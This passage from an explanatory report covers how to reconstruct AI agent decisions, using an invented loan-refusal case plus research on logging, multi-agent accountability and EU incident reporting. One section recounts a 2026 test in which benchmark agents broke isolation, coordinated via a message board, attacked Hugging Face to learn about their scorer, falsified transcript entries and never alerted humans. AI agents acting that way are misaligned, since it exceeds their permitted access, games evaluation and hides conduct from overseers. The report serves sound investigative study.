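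His main example is a bank where one agent is allowed to read confidential files about a merger and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The bank breaks the rules only if information from the files ends up in a message, and a plain list of reads and messages wouldn't show whether that happened. The bank would also need to record where each message's content came from and which sources are confidential.

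The criterion works well for one question about A-17, whether the sentence about the default reached the model that declined the application. The log contains the summary and the full prompt, so an investigator can trace the sentence from one to the other. The sentence didn't need a "settled default" label at the time, because anyone can read and classify it now. Janssen allows for this by accepting a "functionally equivalent form" of the two features. For the lender, logging relations is more urgent than logging labels, because an investigator can label a stored text years later but can't recover when somebody revoked a permission if no system recorded the time.

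Janssen's criterion is less helpful on whether a person could have intervened. A bare action log fails the criterion on this question, yet the three seconds before the letter on A-17 went out clearly left nobody time to intervene. If the message to the trading desk left before the other agent first opened the merger files, the times alone also rule out a leak from that reading. Neither example contradicts his definition, which requires a procedure that works in every case, and a two-hour delay would have left the first question open. But an investigator has only one case to settle, and should check the times before giving up on a log that fails the criterion.

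The hardest test is whether the default caused the refusal. This is also a yes-or-no question about how two events are related, so the record would have to state whether one caused the other. A "reason" field that the model fills in would give the record the required form, but the entry could still be false. Janssen presents his two features as necessary, but accepts that a record with both may still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or made in bad faith.

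One might object that the criterion is obvious, because a record can't establish a fact it contains nothing about. Janssen plans an experiment that could support this objection. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, the first using an action log, the second a log with provenance, and the third a record with both provenance and legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, he would regard the criterion as "false or trivial". He had no results to report in July 2026.

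### Logs that nobody could connect to a case

A record may lack a link as simple as which customer an event belongs to. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity and background of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day, while the older process typically took two to three days. But without extra work, none of the agent frameworks produced a record of each decision that could support the reasons US law requires a lender to give.

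The deployment logged its tool calls well enough for fixing bugs, but the logs didn't include the case number. An auditor who started from a refused applicant therefore couldn't reliably find the lookups and policy checks behind the refusal. The team then required every tool call to carry the case number, which meant changing every tool's interface. After that, internal auditors could reconstruct the whole chain of tool calls from the number alone.

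Internal auditors also found that the agents were demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them, because the agents were applying an outdated policy. No one had attacked the system, and each case would have looked normal by itself. The agents now record the identifier, version and retrieval time of each policy they use, so an investigator who discovers a wrong version can search for everyone it affected.

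Guda and colleagues propose running the reconstruction before a decision takes effect. Software collects all events with the case number and checks that their numbering has no gaps and that a valid policy, the tool calls and the decision are present. It returns "complete", "incomplete" or "failed", and any case that isn't complete goes to a person. The lender would benefit from doing the same, because it can still repair a broken trace on the day of the decision but probably not a year later.

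The paper proves that the check returns "complete" exactly when the five control conditions hold, provided that every tool call and model call passes through the logging software. This is a useful guarantee that evidence is present, but it doesn't establish that the recorded factors influenced the model, because the software stores whatever factors the deciding component reports.

The paper also describes another check, which compares the recorded factors with those the policy implies. Guda and colleagues concede that it would miss a hidden instruction if the policy allowed the outcome anyway. It would also miss the problem in A-17, because the lender's policy permits a refusal after a "marginal" result. The paper is the team's own account of one deployment and gives no figures on how often reconstructions were wrong.

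### Decisions spread over several agents

Reconstructing a decision is harder when several agents share it. Suppose the lender splits the credit agent into three. The first reads the bank statements and misses a salary payment, the second calculates affordability from the lower income, and the third declines the loan. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) identifies three problems that would arise here.

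He calls the first problem "decision diffusion", because no single step contains the decision. The third agent's record would look faultless, since that agent applied the policy correctly to the figures it received. He calls the second "evidence fragmentation". Each agent keeps its own log in its own format, and the instructions one agent gave another may disappear when the task ends. The last is "responsibility ambiguity". The agent with the authority to decline never saw the statements, which were read by an agent that made no decision.

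Solozobov also compares four kinds of system by how many of six types of evidence each produces without extra instrumentation. The types include the inputs, the logic, the thresholds and any overrides.

| Kind of system | Types of evidence produced by design, out of six |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 |
| Machine-learning model combined with fixed rules | 3 |
| Machine-learning model with a human reviewer | 1 |
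| Several agents that delegate to one another | 0 |

These are his own ratings, and he hasn't tested them on real investigations. The bottom row also excludes single agents with a tightly limited set of tools, and the credit agent is currently one of these. Still, the order makes sense, and it is another reason to let code apply the final rule, since a system with fixed rules has its thresholds on file even if nobody logged them.

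Solozobov wants agents to fill these gaps by keeping linked records of each delegation, much like those in the lender's event schema. He adds that an agent's own rationale isn't enough unless something else, such as a check performed by code, confirms it. His proposal assumes that every agent can produce such records, and he admits that a commercial model behind an API may not be able to.

He also warns that a complete archive can hide mistakes. If a wrongly refused applicant never complains, the file looks the same as one for a correct refusal. An investigator who studies only complaints will miss these cases.

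### The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face

The fullest public reconstruction of what AI agents did, and why, concerns a July 2026 test at OpenAI. The agents were running on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a place to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

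*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two people from METR and one from Redwood Research learned in six days on site at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of which were fragments of files.

The agents' reasoning suggested that the main motive for the attack was to understand the program that scored the test. Their actions alone could easily look like an attempt to steal answers, since agents downloaded private datasets. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and tagged 97 as wanting access to the scoring program or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. For the primary motive, it chose understanding the scoring program for about 60% of the agents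 and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running such a check. This false belief explains much of the attack, and an investigator would have struggled to infer it from a list of commands.

The transcripts also contain evidence of what the agents knew. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One such passage ends with "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

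On the scale above, the finding about motive is supported, because the agents' messages and work assignments agree with their written reasoning. The agents had also already worked out how to generate correct answers, so they had less need to steal any. But written reasoning can omit what drove an action, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. They also couldn't rerun the main model without the false belief to see whether it still attacked, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

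The investigators did not know at first how much of the record they had. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and provided a larger set for the third visit. To test that set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had AI agents search for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and failed to identify an author for only one. The investigators concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

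The lender can use this method by picking 100 refusal letters at random and looking for the trace behind each. An incomplete set of records can also mislead people. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until the third visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for single actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that displays the date. If the times of messages *a* and *b* are known, the estimate for a message *k* between them is:

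$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

If an agent saw 10:00 at message 200 and 10:30 at message 260, interpolation would put message 220 at about 10:10. The investigators tested this method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, and errors are likely to be larger where an agent rarely saw the time. The lender can avoid having to estimate times by having the recorder timestamp every event.

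Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some ended early. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, so the investigators paraphrased the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their findings.

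The amount of text was probably the most serious limitation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided for free, or about $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

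This was a laboratory test, and the investigators had access that no ordinary deployer has. They read raw chains of thought, questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data. If the lender's agent did something similar, the lender would have its own action log and, at best, summaries of the reasoning. Its one advantage is that the record is short enough for an employee to read everything the agent received and returned on A-17 in an afternoon, without relying on an AI agent to go through it.

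### Reporting a serious incident

A provider may have to notify the authorities of an incident long before it has finished investigating. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system on the EU market to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

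The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A company that only deploys the system must immediately inform the provider first, and then the authorities.

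Because a reasonable likelihood is enough, a supported answer can trigger the duty to report. The lender couldn't wait for proof that its agent caused the harm, and its records might never provide that proof. Article 73 also lets a provider send an incomplete report and complete it later. This allowance is realistic, given that Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their account after each return visit, the last of which began 16 days after the first.

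After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Fixing the prompt right away could destroy the evidence, so the lender should instead send applications to staff, preserve the release as it was and experiment on a copy.

One refusal that breaks the lender's own policy on settled defaults probably isn't a serious incident. A pattern of refusals that discriminated by ethnic origin could be, because EU law on discrimination protects a fundamental right. If other EU rules already impose equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system, as they may for a bank, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 appears to have applied since August 2026, though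 there is the same doubt about its start date as about that of the right to an explanation.

### Answering the complaint about A-17

Suppose the applicant behind A-17 complains two months after the refusal. The letter cites an insufficient affordability margin, but the applicant suspects the real reason was a debt they repaid years ago. The complaint and the findings below are invented, like the rest of the case.

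The investigator first checks the trace and finds it intact and complete. The lender also has a decision record for the agent as it ran that day, when the model made the final choice, before any change to a fixed rule. The record contains the figures from the application form, the affordability calculation, the "marginal" result and the policy that applied.

| Question | Source | Answer | Grade |
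|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read about the settled default? | Action log | Yes, the sentence was in the prompt for the call that led to the refusal | Shown |
| Did the default affect the affordability figures? | Action log | No, the agent sent them four seconds before it received the summary, and nothing earlier mentions the default | Shown |
| Did an employee review the refusal? | Action log | No, the letter went out three seconds after the agent requested the refusal | Shown |
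| Does "marginal" follow from the figures? | Decision record | Yes, 70 euros would be left each month after the instalment | Shown |
| Did the policy allow a refusal? | Decision record | Yes, provided that the agent disregarded the default | Shown |
| Are the figures true? | Decision record, checked against the bank statements | The income matches, but some living costs are a matter of judgement | Supported |
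| Did the default lead to the refusal? | Rerun without the default | Very probably | Supported |
| Did the applicant's ethnic origin play a part? | None for a single case | The lender would have to compare many applications | Not answerable |

The applicant asked about the default, and the employee can answer that only with the rerun. A hurried employee might stop at the decision record, which would be enough for a tidy reply defending the refusal.

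The lender reruns the last model call from the logged prompt, including the sentence about the default in only half of the runs. It uses the stored tool results, because a new request to the credit bureau might return different data. It also disconnects the decision tool so that nobody receives a second refusal letter. In the reruns described earlier, the agent declined in 16 of 20 runs with the sentence and in 2 of 20 without it.

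Chance is a poor explanation for this difference. If the sentence made no difference and the 18 refusals were spread over the 40 runs at random, at least 16 would fall in the group with the sentence only about once in 120,000 tries. The earlier estimate that at least 14 of the 16 refusals depended on the sentence follows from the refusal rates with it, *p₁*, and without it, *p₀*:

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.80 - 0.10}{0.80} = 0.875$$

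If the original run was typical of how the agent handles this prompt, the chance that it would not have declined A-17 without the sentence is at least 87.5%. But twenty runs of each kind are too few to make that figure reliable. If both true rates were at the unfavourable ends of their 95% intervals, 58% and 30%, the minimum would drop to about 48%. With the same proportions in 200 runs of each kind, the intervals would be narrower, and the same worst-case calculation would give about 80%. Four hundred model calls are a reasonable expense for a complaint that the lender may have to answer in court.

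The rerun can show that the sentence changes how the current agent treats this application, but not what happened in the original run. As Solozobov points out, a language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so the log records one of several possible outcomes. A-17 could be a refusal that would have happened without the sentence.

The comparison also assumes that neither the model nor the supplier's software around it has changed. If the agent had declined only twice in 20 runs with the original prompt, the lender would have to suspect a change or accept that the refusal was a rare result. If the supplier had retired the model, a rerun on its successor would provide little evidence about A-17.

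Removing the sentence about the default also shortens the prompt and may change how the summary reads. The lender should therefore add a third set of runs that replaces that sentence with a harmless one of similar length, such as one about a closed savings account. If the agent rarely declines in those runs either, the default itself is the likely cause.

If the agent had declined 16 times both with and without the sentence, the lender could tell the applicant that the default probably made no difference. But the default and something else in the file, such as the two open loans, might each have been enough for a refusal. The lender could detect this only with runs that remove both.

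The lender can now reply honestly. It can write that its system automatically refused the application after a marginal affordability result. It can also explain that the system's input included information about a settled debt it was supposed to disregard, and that this information made a refusal much more likely in repeated tests. It can add that an employee has decided the application again without that information, and give the new decision with reasons.

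It should then search the log for other people the same release refused after a "marginal" result and a mention of a settled default. It should run the same test on each case, whether or not the person complained.
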